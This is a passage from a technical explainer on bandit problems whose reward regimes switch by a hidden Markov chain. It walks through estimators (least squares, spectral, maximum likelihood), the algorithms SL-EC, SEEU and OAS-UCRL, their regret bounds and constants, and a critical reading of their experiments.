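| 1, 0 | 0.16·W₁₁ + 0.64·W₁₂ + 0.04·W₂₁ + 0.16·W₂₂ | 0.178 | 0.170 |
| 0, 1 | 0.16·W₁₁ + 0.04·W₁₂ + 0.64·W₂₁ + 0.16·W₂₂ | 0.178 | 0.180 |
| 0, 0 | 0.04·W₁₁ + 0.16·W₁₂ + 0.16·W₂₁ + 0.64·W₂₂ | 0.322 | 0.320 |

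Solving with the observed shares gives W₁₁ = 0.467, W₁₂ = 0.033, W₂₁ = 0.050 and W₂₂ = 0.450. Each row sums to 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives switching probabilities of 0.067 from regime 1 and 0.100 from regime 2. The true value is 0.1 for both.

With 1,000 pairs, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, so these results are a little better than usual. Least squares can return a slightly negative share, which the learner would have to correct before using. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 pulls.

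The full method repeats every ordered pair of arms N times. Russo and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors and a term for how fast the chain mixes, the error in P is at most of order

I·√M / ( σ²·w_min·√N ),

where I is the number of arms, M the number of regimes and w_min the smallest long-run share of any regime. The number σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of known reward probabilities, with one row per combination of arm and reward and one column per regime. It is zero if the columns are linearly dependent and small if they nearly are. In the running example σ² is 0.72. If the payout probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, it would be 0.02, and the learner would need about 1,300 times as many pulls for the same error bound.

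This method requires only that the chain is ergodic and σ is positive, so P does not have to be invertible. If the regime were redrawn every round, the learner could detect this from the pair frequencies because it would already know the payout probabilities.

N repetitions take 2I²N pulls, so the method is slow when there are many arms. Since the reward probabilities are known, the learner can compute σ for every subset of arms of a chosen size before playing, then use only the subset with the largest σ. Russo and colleagues tested this with eight arms and five regimes, using three arms for estimation. Over ten runs, the subset with the largest σ gave clearly smaller errors than the one with the smallest.

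### Exploring first, then committing

Russo and colleagues build this estimator into an algorithm called SL-EC, short for "switching latent explore then commit". For the first T₀ rounds, it cycles through the pairs of arms. It then estimates P once, starts from equal probabilities for all regimes, and updates that belief with all the rewards seen so far. In every later round, it pulls the arm with the highest expected reward under its current belief, then updates the belief.

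Exploration costs at most T₀, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. It leaves an error in P of order 1/√T₀, and the belief-error bound turns this into a loss of at most order L/√T₀ per later round, where L is the same large constant as L2 in the earlier bound. The total is at most of order

T₀ + L·T/√T₀.

Setting T₀ in proportion to (L·T)^(2/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of order T^(2/3). The proof requires every transition probability to be positive, but the estimator does not.

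The benchmark is myopic. In each round it is the highest expected reward under the belief that a player who knew the true P would hold, given the learner's own arms and rewards. This can be well below the belief benchmark when probing is valuable. In their regret formula, Russo and colleagues also credit the learner with the expected reward under its own estimated belief, which may be higher than its true expected reward. The two differ by no more than the belief error, however, so Russo and colleagues' T^(2/3) rate also holds for what the learner actually earns.

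The theoretical T₀ is again too large to be practical. In the running example, L is about 6,481, so T₀ would be more than 20 million rounds, ignoring logarithms, in a game of only a million. For their experiments, Russo and colleagues divided the theoretical value by (10L)^(2/3), which would leave about 17,000 rounds here. This keeps the T^(2/3) rate but multiplies the regret bound by (10L)^(1/3), or about 40. They believe, but do not prove, that no algorithm can improve the rate for this class of problems, because in the worst cases only pulling all the arms reveals the regime.

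One simulation, with three regimes, four arms and five possible rewards, compared SL-EC with three methods that ignore the hidden chain: random exploration in a fixed share of rounds, UCB on a sliding window of recent rewards, and a version of Exp3 for changing rewards. It also included the particle method of Hong and colleagues, which was given the true reward distributions and an informative prior for the transitions. Over five runs, SL-EC's regret was high while it explored and then grew much more slowly. Most of the other methods had roughly linear regret, and the particle method fell behind SL-EC in the long run.

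A second test used the MovieLens 1M film ratings. Russo and colleagues grouped users into five clusters with similar tastes, treated each cluster as a regime, and had the learner recommend one of 18 genres in each round. SL-EC again had the lowest regret over the horizon they tested. They chose the transition matrix themselves, favouring long stays and moves between similar clusters, so the test does not show that real tastes switch this way. They also acknowledge that most of the competitors lacked SL-EC's knowledge of the rewards. SL-EC's advantage would disappear if the regime were redrawn uniformly in every round, because knowing P would not help.

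Their comparison with spectral estimation used 20 arms and five possible rewards, with ten runs per setting. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the spectral method the reward distributions of all 20 arms in the current regime at every step, as if it had pulled them all. The least-squares method used three arms. The table shows the average error in P, measured as the square root of the sum of its entries' squared errors.

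| Model | Regimes | Samples | Spectral | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly deterministic | 2 | 15,000 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Nearly deterministic | 3 | 150,000 | 0.155 | 0.007 |
| Nearly deterministic | 3 | 900,000 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Nearly deterministic | 5 | 900,000 | 0.241 | 0.012 |
| More random | 2 | 270,000 | 0.158 | 0.013 |
| More random | 3 | 900,000 | 0.419 | 0.005 |

With two nearly deterministic regimes, least squares and the spectral method are about equally accurate. In the other settings, least squares is far more accurate. For larger models with more randomness, the spectral method did not converge with hundreds of thousands of samples, and using more exhausted the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

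Sampling noise alone cannot explain the spectral errors. With three nearly deterministic regimes, six times as much data should have cut the error by a factor of about 2.4, but the error hardly changed. The error in the estimated reward probabilities fell from 0.017 to 0.009, so the problem is probably in how the procedure recovers the transitions, perhaps because some runs matched the regimes wrongly. The experiment is strong evidence against this implementation, but weaker evidence about what spectral methods can achieve.

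### Likelihood methods

Statisticians more often estimate hidden Markov models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that give the observed rewards the highest probability. This probability, the likelihood, can be computed with the belief update. The belief before each round gives a probability for the reward that then occurs, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. For the earlier sequence of two payouts and two failures from A, a switching probability of 0.1 gives a likelihood of 0.5 · 0.644 · 0.299 · 0.472 = 0.045, while 0.05 gives 0.036. Four rewards provide only slight evidence for the true value, 0.1, but the evidence accumulates over more rounds.

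The likelihood remains valid when the learner chooses arms based on its belief. The learner's choices depend only on past arms and rewards, so they contribute the same factor to the likelihood under every set of parameters, and this factor cancels when parameters are compared. In principle, maximum likelihood can therefore use every round, while the spectral method can use only rounds in which the arm was chosen at random. Bayesian learners that keep a probability distribution over the parameters rely on the same property.

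Maximising the likelihood is difficult. The standard tool is the Baum–Welch algorithm, a form of expectation-maximisation (EM). Starting from a guess at the parameters, it computes the probability of each regime in each round, given both earlier and later rewards. It then re-estimates the payout and switching probabilities as averages weighted by these probabilities, and repeats. No step lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a poor solution. For instance, if the first guess gives both regimes the same payout probabilities, every later estimate does too. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give the lack of a general guarantee against poor solutions as a reason to use spectral methods.

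EM has guarantees when it starts close enough to the true parameters, and *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm* (2015) covers hidden Markov models. Abraham and colleagues add that some of EM's reported failures occurred where the two outcome distributions were nearly equal, which they believe makes the parameters nearly impossible to learn by any method.

Some finite-sample guarantees for maximum likelihood already existed when Zhou and colleagues described them as an open problem in 2021. *Nonasymptotic control of the MLE for misspecified nonparametric hidden Markov models* (Lehéricy, 2018) analyses a penalised version computed from one long sequence. It bounds how far the fitted distribution of observations is from the true one, but not the error in the parameters. The bound holds even when the true process is not a hidden Markov model, provided the process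 mixes and forgets its past exponentially fast. It contains a term of order (log n)⁸/n, which, with its constant set to 1, falls below 1 only after about 200 billion observations.

Pham and colleagues prove a more recent bound for observations with normally distributed noise of known covariance. For n independent sequences of fixed length, the distance between the fitted and true distributions shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. They use this to bound the error in the parameters, and these bounds worsen as the states' average observations move closer together. If Δ is the smallest distance between any two averages, the error bound for the averages grows as 1/Δ² when at most two are close together, and as 1/Δ⁶ when four are. Pham and colleagues also consider a model with too many states, a likely mistake for a shop owner who doesn't know how many kinds of demand there are. The error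 bound for the averages then shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many sequences rather than four times as many.

Neither theorem applies directly to a regime-switching bandit. Both concern an observer who doesn't influence what is measured, whereas a bandit learner's choice of arm determines which reward distribution it samples. Both also assume that the estimator finds the global maximum of the likelihood, which Baum–Welch may not find.

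## The first sublinear bound against the belief benchmark

Zhou and colleagues combine spectral estimation, belief tracking and optimism in an algorithm, SEEU (Spectral Exploration and Exploitation with UCB). They prove that its regret against the belief benchmark grows no faster than T^(2/3)·√(log T). As far as they know, no earlier algorithm had sublinear regret in a bandit with hidden regime switching.

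The theorem makes the same three assumptions as the estimation and belief-error results: the transition matrix is invertible, the regimes' mean-reward vectors are linearly independent, and every transition probability is positive.

### How SEEU works

SEEU divides the rounds into episodes. The user chooses two whole numbers, τ1 and τ2, and a small failure probability δ. In episode k, the learner follows six steps.

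1. It explores for τ1 rounds, picking every arm with equal probability.
2. It estimates the mean rewards and the transition matrix by the spectral method, using the random rounds from all episodes so far. There are τ1·k of these. It leaves out all exploitation rounds, because its choices in them depended on earlier rewards.
3. It forms a confidence set, which contains every model close enough to the estimate. The set is wide enough to include the true model with probability at least 1 − δ/k³.
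4. It searches this set for the most favourable model, the one with the highest optimal long-run reward ρ*.
5. It recomputes its belief under the new model by replaying all arms and rewards since round 1, including those from exploitation.
6. It exploits for τ2·√k rounds, following the optimal belief-based policy for the chosen model and updating the belief after each reward.

The exploration phases all have the same length, while the exploitation phases get longer. The episodes below use τ1 = 100 and τ2 = 1,000, one of the settings that Zhou and colleagues tried.

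| Episode | Random rounds | Exploitation rounds | Share of random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| 25 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

A million rounds contain about 130 of these episodes, and so about 13,000 random rounds.

The learner can't carry its belief over from one episode to the next, because the old belief came from an older model in which the regime labels may have been swapped. Replaying the full history to recompute the belief takes about 50 million updates over the million rounds, which is little work for a computer. In the running example, replaying only the last 100 rounds would give practically the same belief, because the influence of older rounds fades quickly.

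In an ordinary bandit, an optimistic pull also improves the estimates. Optimism lacks this benefit in SEEU, which never uses data from its exploitation rounds for estimation. Zhou and colleagues write that they use optimism, rather than the plain estimates, because it makes the analysis easier.

It also creates two practical difficulties. The width of the confidence set depends on constants the learner may not know, such as how fast the chain mixes. The theorem needs only an upper bound on them, but a safe bound can be too large to be useful. In the running example, the constant for the transition matrix is about 15 billion, so the confidence set would not rule out any transition matrix until the learner had made more than 10^20 random pulls. Zhou and colleagues mention tuning the constants by hand as an alternative.

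The other difficulty is the search in step 4, which for a small model could run over a grid of candidates. Suppose the model it finds in episode k falls short of the best one by c/√k in long-run reward. Over τ2·√k exploitation rounds, this adds c·τ2 to the regret in every episode, and the total stays of order T^(2/3). If the shortfall is instead c in every episode, even as the estimates improve, the extra regret is about c per round, which is linear in T. The grid therefore has to become finer as play goes on, which takes increasing amounts of computation.

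### Why the regret grows as T^(2/3)

The proof counts the episodes and shows that each of them adds at most a constant to the regret, apart from logarithmic factors.

The sum of √k from k = 1 to K is about (2/3)·K^(3/2), so K episodes take about (2/3)·τ2·K^(3/2) rounds once the exploitation phases dominate. Setting this equal to T gives K ≈ (1.5·T/τ2)^(2/3), or about 131 episodes for a million rounds and τ2 = 1,000.

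The regret from exploration is easy to bound. The proof counts the learner's reward in its random rounds as zero, so each exploration phase adds at most τ1·ρ* to the regret.

For exploitation, suppose that the true model lies in the confidence set in every episode. The probability that this fails in at least one episode is at most the sum of δ/k³ over all k, which is less than 1.5·δ. Let ρ_k be the optimal long-run reward of the model chosen in episode k. The learner chose the most favourable model in a set that contains the true one, so ρ_k is at least ρ*, and this is the only step of the proof that requires optimism.

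Let b be the correct belief in some exploitation round and b_k the belief that the learner computes from its model. Write r(b, i) for the true expected reward of the chosen arm i, and r_k(b_k, i) for the expected reward that the learner calculates. Then the expected regret in that round satisfies

ρ* − r(b, i) ≤ [ρ_k − r_k(b_k, i)] + [r_k(b_k, i) − r(b, i)].

The bracket on the right is the amount by which the learner overestimates its own reward. The learner may have the wrong mean rewards, the wrong belief, or both. The belief-error bound limits the error in the belief to L1 times the reward error plus L2 times the transition error in every round.

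The bracket on the left compares the model's long-run average with its reward in this round. The learner follows the optimal policy for the model, so the Bellman equation gives

ρ_k − r_k(b_k, i) = E_k[v_k(b_k′)] − v_k(b_k),

where v_k is the bias function of the chosen model, b_k′ is the learner's next belief, and E_k is the average that the model predicts. If the next belief always equalled its predicted average in value, the right-hand side would be the change in v_k from one round to the next. Over a whole exploitation phase such changes add up to at most one span, D.

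The actual next belief differs from the prediction because rewards are random and the model is slightly wrong. The random deviations mostly cancel, and with probability at least 1 − δ they contribute at most D·√(2T·ln(1/δ)) in total. The model may give a payout the wrong probability, and it may compute the wrong belief once the reward is known. The proof multiplies these errors by bounds on how much v_k can vary, so the span enters again, this time multiplied by L1 and L2.

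What remains is to see how fast the parameter errors shrink. After k exploration phases the learner has τ1·k random rounds, and the spectral error is of order 1/√(τ1·k). The exploitation phase that follows lasts τ2·√k rounds. Its total error is therefore of order

τ2·√k · 1/√(τ1·k) = τ2/√τ1,

and k has dropped out. In the schedule above, episode 25 has 5,000 exploitation rounds and an error proportional to 1/50. Episode 100 has twice as many rounds and half the error, so the product is 100 in both.

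Each episode adds a constant for exploration, at most D for the change in v_k, and a constant for the parameter errors. Multiplying by the number of episodes gives T^(2/3). The difference between the rewards the learner actually gets and their expected values adds only √(2T·ln(1/δ)), or about 3,000 in a million rounds for δ = 0.01. The full statement is that, with probability at least 1 − 3.5·δ,

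regret ≤ C·T^(2/3)·√( log(9(S + 1)T/δ) ) + T₀·ρ*

for all T above T₀. Here S is twice the number of arms, and T₀ is the number of rounds before the learner has enough random pulls for the spectral error bound to apply. The same result holds for rewards with any finite number O of possible values if S is O times the number of arms. To bound the expected regret as well, Zhou and colleagues set δ to 9(S + 1)/T, for which the learner has to know the horizon in advance. Otherwise SEEU runs without knowing it.

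### Other phase lengths

Longer exploitation phases would mean fewer episodes and less exploration. To see whether they would also reduce the total regret, suppose that the exploitation phase in episode k lasts k^a rounds instead of √k, ignoring constants. There are then about T^(1/(a+1)) episodes, and the exploitation regret is the sum of k^a·k^(−1/2) over them.

| Exploitation phase in episode k | Number of episodes, and exploration regret | Exploitation regret | Total |
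|---|---|---|---|
| constant | T | T^(1/2) | T |
| k^(1/4) | T^(4/5) | T^(3/5) | T^(4/5) |
| k^(1/2) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| k | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| k² | T^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(5/6) |

If the exploitation phases are shorter than √k, the learner explores too often, and if they are longer, it plays too long on an outdated estimate. Changing the exploration phases as well would not help. If a learner makes n random pulls in total and its loss per exploitation round is of order 1/√n, its regret is of order n + T/√n, which is at least of order T^(2/3) for any n.

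SL-EC, the explore-then-commit algorithm by Russo and colleagues, has the same rate against the myopic benchmark for the same reason.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which exploitation loss is proportional to the parameter error. The loss may shrink faster than the error, because a slightly wrong belief often reduces reward only slightly. Even then, SEEU's regret would not improve much, because its exploration schedule is fixed. As long as playing random arms loses a constant amount of reward per round, the exploration phases alone produce regret of order T^(2/3).

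### The constants

The constant C depends on the model and on the phase lengths. With M regimes and G = 1 + D·(1 − α)/2, it is

C = 3√2·[ (D + 1 + G·L1)·M^(3/2)·C₁ + G·L2·M^(1/2)·C₂ ]·τ2^(1/3)/τ1^(1/2) + 3(τ1·ρ* + D)/τ2^(2/3) + (D + 1)·√(2·ln(1/δ)).

C₁ and C₂ are the constants in the spectral error bounds for the mean rewards and the transition matrix. The first term comes from parameter errors during exploitation. The middle term comes from exploration and the changes in v_k, and the last term comes from chance.

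In the running example, L1 is 3,240 and L2 is about 6,480. The span bound D(0.1) is about 16,600, but the proof has to use D(0.05), which is about 137,000, because the bound must also cover the estimated models the learner plans with.

Suppose that C₁, C₂, τ1 and τ2 are all 1, δ is 0.01, T₀ is zero and α is 0.05. Then C is about 280 million. Rewards are never negative, so regret cannot exceed T·ρ*, which is 0.659·T here, and any bound above that is uninformative. The theorem's bound falls below 0.659·T only after about 5 × 10^28 rounds, which would take a computer making a billion pulls a second about 1.6 trillion years. Always pulling arm A has a regret of 0.159·T, and the theorem's bound falls below that only after about 4 × 10^30 rounds.

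Choosing τ1 and τ2 to minimize C, with exploration phases of tens of millions of rounds, reduces the horizon from 5 × 10^28 to about 5 × 10^21 rounds, which is still too long. Setting C₁ and C₂ to 1 was also favorable to the bound. If C₂ is 15 billion and the phase lengths are 1 again, the horizon is above 10^58 rounds.

These horizons are so long because they grow with C³. According to Zhou and colleagues, C grows as ε^(−4)·C₁ and ε^(−5)·C₂ when ε, the smallest transition probability, is small. Halving ε can thus multiply C by 32 and the horizon by more than 32,000, even if C₁ and C₂ stay the same. If C were 10, the bound would become informative after about 340,000 rounds.

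The theorem shows that a learner with no initial knowledge of the rewards or the transitions can bring its average loss against the belief benchmark down to zero in every model that meets the three assumptions. This was not obvious, because the learner never sees the regime and has to compute its belief from estimates. The regret bound grows as fast as it does because the algorithm explores in separate phases.

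But the bound can't predict the regret at a million rounds, help a user choose τ1, or show that SEEU beats another algorithm at any practical horizon. A direct calculation is more useful for these questions. In the running example, a random pull loses 0.159 on average against the belief benchmark, so the 13,000 random rounds in the schedule above add about 2,070 to the regret over a million rounds, or 0.3% of the 659,000 that the belief player earns. The rest of the regret depends on how well the spectral method estimates the model from those 13,000 pulls. If the estimates were so poor that the learner did no better than a fixed arm, exploitation would add about 157,000.

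### The lower bound

Zhou and colleagues also argue briefly that regret of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case. They consider I problems, one for each arm. In problem i, arm i gives a reward with probability 0.5 + g, where g is small, and every other arm does so with probability 0.5. These probabilities are the same in every regime, so a player who knows the parameters pulls arm i throughout and never needs a belief. The problems are therefore ordinary bandits with I arms, for which √(I·T) is a known lower bound on regret.

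The rate follows from the size of g, because a learner needs on the order of 1/g² pulls of an arm to detect an advantage of g. If g is about √(I/T), that is about T/I pulls per arm, or all T rounds across the I arms. In at least one of the problems, the learner therefore spends a large share of its rounds on wrong arms and loses about g·T = √(I·T). With two arms and a million rounds, g is about 0.0014 and the regret is on the order of 1,400.

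These problems violate the assumption that the regimes' reward lists are linearly independent, since all the lists are the same. Zhou and colleagues reply that a tiny change in the rewards makes them independent. It does, but the lists are still almost dependent, which makes C₁ and C₂ enormous. Because the upper bound's constant depends on the model, the bound doesn't limit the worst-case regret over problems like these.

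The lower bound has a corresponding limitation, because it relies on a gap g that shrinks as the horizon grows. For any fixed g, an ordinary UCB learner would have regret of order log T in the same problem. The argument therefore does not show that regret must grow as √T in one fixed model, such as the running example. It also does not show whether hiding the regime slows learning, because the regime plays no part in the argument.

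No algorithm can have a uniform guarantee better than √T, and SEEU's rate of T^(2/3) is well above that. Zhou and colleagues think the gap probably comes from their algorithm rather than from the problem. They compare SEEU with explore-then-commit in an ordinary bandit, which has the same worst-case rate although better algorithms reach √T. The obvious improvement would be to learn from the exploitation rounds too, but that requires an estimator with guarantees for data from belief-based choices, which they did not have.

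### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested SEEU on one problem with two regimes and two arms, averaging 500 runs for each method. They plotted regret against horizons from 10,000 to 100,000 rounds on log-log axes, where regret of c·T^a appears as a straight line with slope a. Over this range, linear regret grows tenfold, with slope 1, while T^(2/3) grows by a factor of 4.6.

There were four competitors:

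- a greedy learner that explores at random in 10% of rounds
- UCB on a sliding window of recent rewards, with a tuned window size
- Exp3.S, a version of Exp3 for changing rewards
- the best memoryless policy, which knew all the parameters and could use the last arm as well as the last reward.

All four competitors had slopes close to 1. SEEU's slope was close to 2/3, and changing τ1 and τ2 did not affect it. A version of SEEU given the transition matrix also avoided linear growth. Zhou and colleagues attribute the competitors' linear growth to their not accounting for the hidden states.

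The published parameters do not support this explanation. Under them, the best player who cannot see the regime always pulls arm 1, so the belief benchmark equals the fixed-arm benchmark. Because that player doesn't need its belief to choose an arm, the test can't show whether SEEU tracks the regime well.

That conclusion follows the paper's definition of the mean reward matrix, in which rows are regimes and columns are arms. The printed rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.6), but the matrix might have been transposed by mistake. If its rows are arms, arm 1 pays with probability 0.9 in regime 1 and 0.1 in regime 2, and arm 2 pays with probability 0.5 and 0.6. A myopic player then prefers arm 1 when the belief in regime 1 is above 5/9, and arm 2 when it is below. The belief moves between 1/3 and 3/4, so the best arm does change over time.

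| | Rows are regimes, as defined | Rows are arms |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 looks better when regime 1 has probability above | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Optimal policy without seeing the regime | Always arm 1 | Arm 1, but arm 2 once after each payout from arm 1 |
| Belief benchmark, per round | 0.712 | 0.590 |
| Best fixed arm, per round | 0.712 | 0.547 |
| State-aware benchmark, per round | 0.759 | 0.759 |

Solving the Bellman equation gives the optimal policy in the last column. A reward from arm 1 suggests regime 1, and the regime is more likely to change than to stay, so the reward is a reason to try arm 2 next. One round later, regime 1 is again more likely, whatever the result from arm 2.

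If the matrix is as defined, the competitors' regret is linear for the simpler reason that they never stop pulling arm 2, which earns 0.335 per round on average, 0.376 less than arm 1.

The greedy learner explores in a tenth of its rounds and picks arm 2 in half of those. This exploration alone loses about 0.019 per round, or 1,880 over 100,000 rounds, even after the learner has clearly identified arm 1 as better. When the sliding-window learner's pulls of arm 2 drop out of the window, the bonus for arm 2 rises and the learner tries it again, so with a window of fixed length it pulls arm 2 at a constant rate. Exp3.S explores more when the expected number of changes is set higher, and the experiment set it to T. Under the standard formula for the exploration rate, this setting makes Exp3.S pick arms uniformly at random throughout, which loses 0.188 per round.

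All of this would happen if there were no regimes and the two arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.712 and 0.335. Ordinary UCB, which was not among the algorithms compared, would pull arm 2 less and less often, and its regret would grow roughly as log T.

SEEU's slope also follows from its schedule. With τ1 = 100 and τ2 = 1,000, it makes 600 random pulls in the first 10,000 rounds and 2,800 in the first 100,000. Each random pull loses 0.188 on average, so the totals are about 113 and 527, which gives a slope of 0.67 between the two points. SEEU would show this slope even if it chose arm 1 in every exploitation round from the start, as it will once its estimates are roughly right. The experiment confirms that the share of random rounds falls at the intended rate and that the estimates are good enough to find the better of two very unequal arms.

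The result for the memoryless policy is harder to explain. The policy had access to the parameters and could use the last arm and its reward, which is all the optimal policy needs under either reading of the matrix. Its long-run loss should therefore have been zero, so the reported slope close to 1 does not fit the published parameters. Perhaps the search forced the policy to give each arm some minimum probability, as the usual definition of this benchmark does. Under the definition in the paper, each forced pull of arm 2 would then have added 0.376 to the regret on average, making the regret linear.

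The running example would be a harder test, because a learner that settles on either arm there loses 0.159 per round. SEEU would have to estimate the switching probability and track the regime from its rewards to bring its slope below 1.

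## Whether square-root regret can be reached

SEEU's regret against the belief benchmark grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, while the lower bound is √T. Either a better algorithm exists, or a hidden regime forces regret to grow faster than √T.

SEEU has this rate because it learns only in its separate exploration phases. If every round improved the estimates, the error after t rounds would be of order 1/√t, and the losses would add up to about 2√T, or 2,000 in a million rounds. Learning in every round requires an estimator that works on data collected while choosing arms by belief, and the arms that look best must also be informative.

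### An estimator for belief-based play

Russo and colleagues give such an estimator in *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models*. The algorithm is given the probability of each reward in each regime and estimates only the transition probabilities, which may differ from arm to arm in their general model. The estimator uses pairs of consecutive rounds, as the explore-then-commit algorithm SL-EC does, but it does not need a fixed schedule of arms.

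In the running example, suppose the player stays with an arm after a payout and switches after a failure. The rounds in which it pulls A then split into the following long-run shares.

| Reward from A | Next arm | Next reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.4516 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.1924 |
| 0 | B | 1 | 0.1924 |
| 0 | B | 0 | 0.1636 |

The learner starts with the second reward. After a payout, the player pulls A again, which pays with probability 0.8 in regime 1 and 0.2 in regime 2. The payouts in the first two rows then imply that a payout was followed by regime 1 in 0.538 of all cases and by regime 2 in 0.106. After a failure, the player pulls B, and the same calculation gives 0.154 for regime 1 and 0.202 for regime 2.

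The learner then turns to the first reward. In 0.538 of all rounds, A paid and the next regime was 1. In another 0.154, A failed and the next regime was 1. This is possible only if 0.666 of all rounds started in regime 1 and led to regime 1, and 0.026 started in regime 2 and led to regime 1. For rounds that led to regime 2, the shares that started in regimes 1 and 2 are 0.074 and 0.234. Regime 1 therefore continued with probability 0.666/(0.666 + 0.074) = 0.9, and regime 2 ended with probability 0.026/(0.026 + 0.234) = 0.1, which are the true values.

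The spectral method fails on such data because this round's reward determines the next arm. Here the learner knows what reward the next arm gives in each regime, so it can correct for the choice of arm.

In their derivation, Russo and colleagues state the link between rewards and regimes separately for each next arm, which is false when the next arm depends on the last reward. In the example, the pairs whose next arm is A give a share of −0.179 for moves from regime 2 to regime 1, while the pairs whose next arm is B give 0.205. Only their sum, 0.026, is correct. The estimator is still sound because the algorithm adds the results over next arms before it replaces negative values with zero. Whatever rule chooses the next arm, each pair contributes the correct transition probability on average, and the random errors cancel at the usual rate.

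### Square-root regret with known rewards

The full algorithm, Action-wise OAS-UCRL, chooses arms at random only in an initial episode. At the start of every later episode, it estimates the transitions from all the data so far and then plays optimistically, as SEEU does. Each later episode ends when the learner has pulled some arm as often in that episode as in all earlier episodes combined.

This rule keeps the number of episodes small. An arm's pull count can double only about 20 times in a million rounds, so with two arms there are at most about 40 episodes. The number of episodes matters because the error bound for an arm pulled N times under k different policies is of order √(k/N), and here k grows only as log T.

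The doubling also explains the regret. After N pulls, the estimate's error is about 1/√N. The learner makes at most about N more pulls before the next estimate, so it loses about √N over those pulls. Adding up these losses over all the doublings gives about 2.4√T. Russo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret against the unrestricted belief benchmark is at most of order √(T·log T). So the hidden regime does not force regret of order T^(2/3) when the learner knows the reward distributions and every arm is informative.

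The earlier algorithm OAS-UCRL plays every arm with probability at least ι in each round. Against the belief benchmark, this adds regret of order ιT, and estimation errors add regret of order √T/ι^(3/2). Setting ι to about T^(−1/5) balances the two terms and gives regret of order T^(4/5), or about 63,000 over a million rounds if constants are ignored. This rate is worse than SEEU's, but OAS-UCRL has √T regret against policies held to the same minimum probability.

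The constant in the new bound is still large. It contains the factor 4(1 − ε)³/ε⁴, where ε is the smallest transition probability, and this factor alone is 29,160 in the running example. With the true bias span of 0.47 and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound falls below the regret of always pulling arm A only after about 4 × 10^14 rounds. Using the proven bound on the span instead of its true value raises this to about 8 × 10^23 rounds.

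The experiments are more encouraging. Russo and colleagues first tested the estimator on problems with five and ten states, using policies that changed every 10,000 rounds. The error fell as data from different policies accumulated, but it stayed higher for arms that the policies seldom chose or whose observations barely distinguished the states. These policies were partly random, so this test did not cover the deterministic policies in the theorem.

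The regret test used a problem with three states, four actions and four possible observations. Averaged over ten runs, Action-wise OAS-UCRL had lower regret than every competitor. SEEU had the highest, even though Russo and colleagues gave it the observation probabilities. They attribute SEEU's result to the large samples that spectral estimation needs and to its separate exploration phases. OAS-UCRL did worse than Action-wise OAS-UCRL partly because it estimated the transitions from its latest episode alone. A test on one small problem is weak evidence for a growth rate, but it supports the idea that reusing data helps at realistic horizons.

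### Arms that cannot separate the regimes

The theorem requires every arm, on its own, to have linearly independent reward distributions across the regimes. Both arms in the running example meet this condition. No arm with 0/1 rewards can meet it when there are three regimes, because each distribution is a pair of numbers and any three such pairs are linearly dependent. An arm that has the same reward distribution in every regime fails even when there are two, so the theorem does not cover the safe-and-risky example.

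Russo and colleagues defend the condition with cases that have more possible observations than states, such as a conversation with many possible words and few topics. The condition fails for the shop owner who sees only whether a customer bought if demand can be weak, middling or strong, because there are then three states but only two possible observations. Recording how many units each customer buys might restore it.

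In a general POMDP, each arm can have its own transition matrix, so the learner has to learn the transitions for each arm. In a regime-switching bandit, all arms share one matrix, so the learner can use an informative arm to learn about the transitions that occur while it pulls other arms. This suggests that a weaker condition should be enough. No theorem discussed here proves this, but the safe-and-risky example shows why it is plausible and what the obstacle is.

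The best player in that example always takes the safe arm after the risky arm fails. Two risky pulls in a row therefore always start in regime 1, so they contain no direct evidence of the probability that regime 2 ends. The pair-based estimator could not estimate this probability if it were applied only to informative pairs.

The player can estimate the probability of leaving regime 2 from its probes. Each probe comes five rounds after the last failure and succeeds with probability 0.336, a value that depends on both switching probabilities. The player makes about 120,000 probes in a million rounds, enough to make the estimate accurate to within about 0.0005. It would make these probes anyway, so it gives up no extra reward for the information.

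A proof would need an estimator, such as maximum likelihood, that handles informative pulls separated by varying gaps. It would also have to address the case where the learner's estimates wrongly imply that probing is not worthwhile, since the learner could then stop collecting the data that would correct them. Optimism should help, because an optimistic learner keeps probing as long as its confidence set contains a model in which probing leads to high enough reward.

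### Posterior sampling and the hidden counts

A rate of T^(2/3) can also appear without exploration phases. In *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs*, Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021) analyse PSRL-POMDP, a form of Thompson sampling for learners that know the observation probabilities. At the start of each episode, the learner draws a transition model from its posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data, and then follows the optimal policy for that model.

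If the true model belongs to a known finite set, the Bayesian regret grows only as log T, because the posterior probability of the wrong models falls exponentially. The proof assumes that any two candidates make measurably different predictions after every possible history. Two versions of the running example, with switching probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, violate this assumption in the first round, because both predict a payout with probability 0.5 from an even starting belief.

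For a continuous range of models, the regret bound is of order T^(2/3). When states are visible, the error in an estimated transition probability depends on how often the learner has taken a given action in a given state. Here the states are hidden, so the learner cannot know that number and instead uses a pseudo-count based on the expected number given its observations. The proof shows that the pseudo-count falls below a share x of the true count with probability at most x. The resulting regret is of order √(T/x) + xT. Setting x to T^(−1/3) balances the two terms and gives the T^(2/3) bound. With a million rounds, x is 0.01 and each term is 10,000.

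That step allows far worse errors than a forgetting chain should produce. If all transition and observation probabilities are positive, distant states are nearly independent given the data, so the true count of a frequently used action should stay close to its expectation. The pseudo-count would then rarely fall below half of the true count, and this part of the regret would be of order √T. This heuristic argument suggests that the exponent comes from the method of proof.

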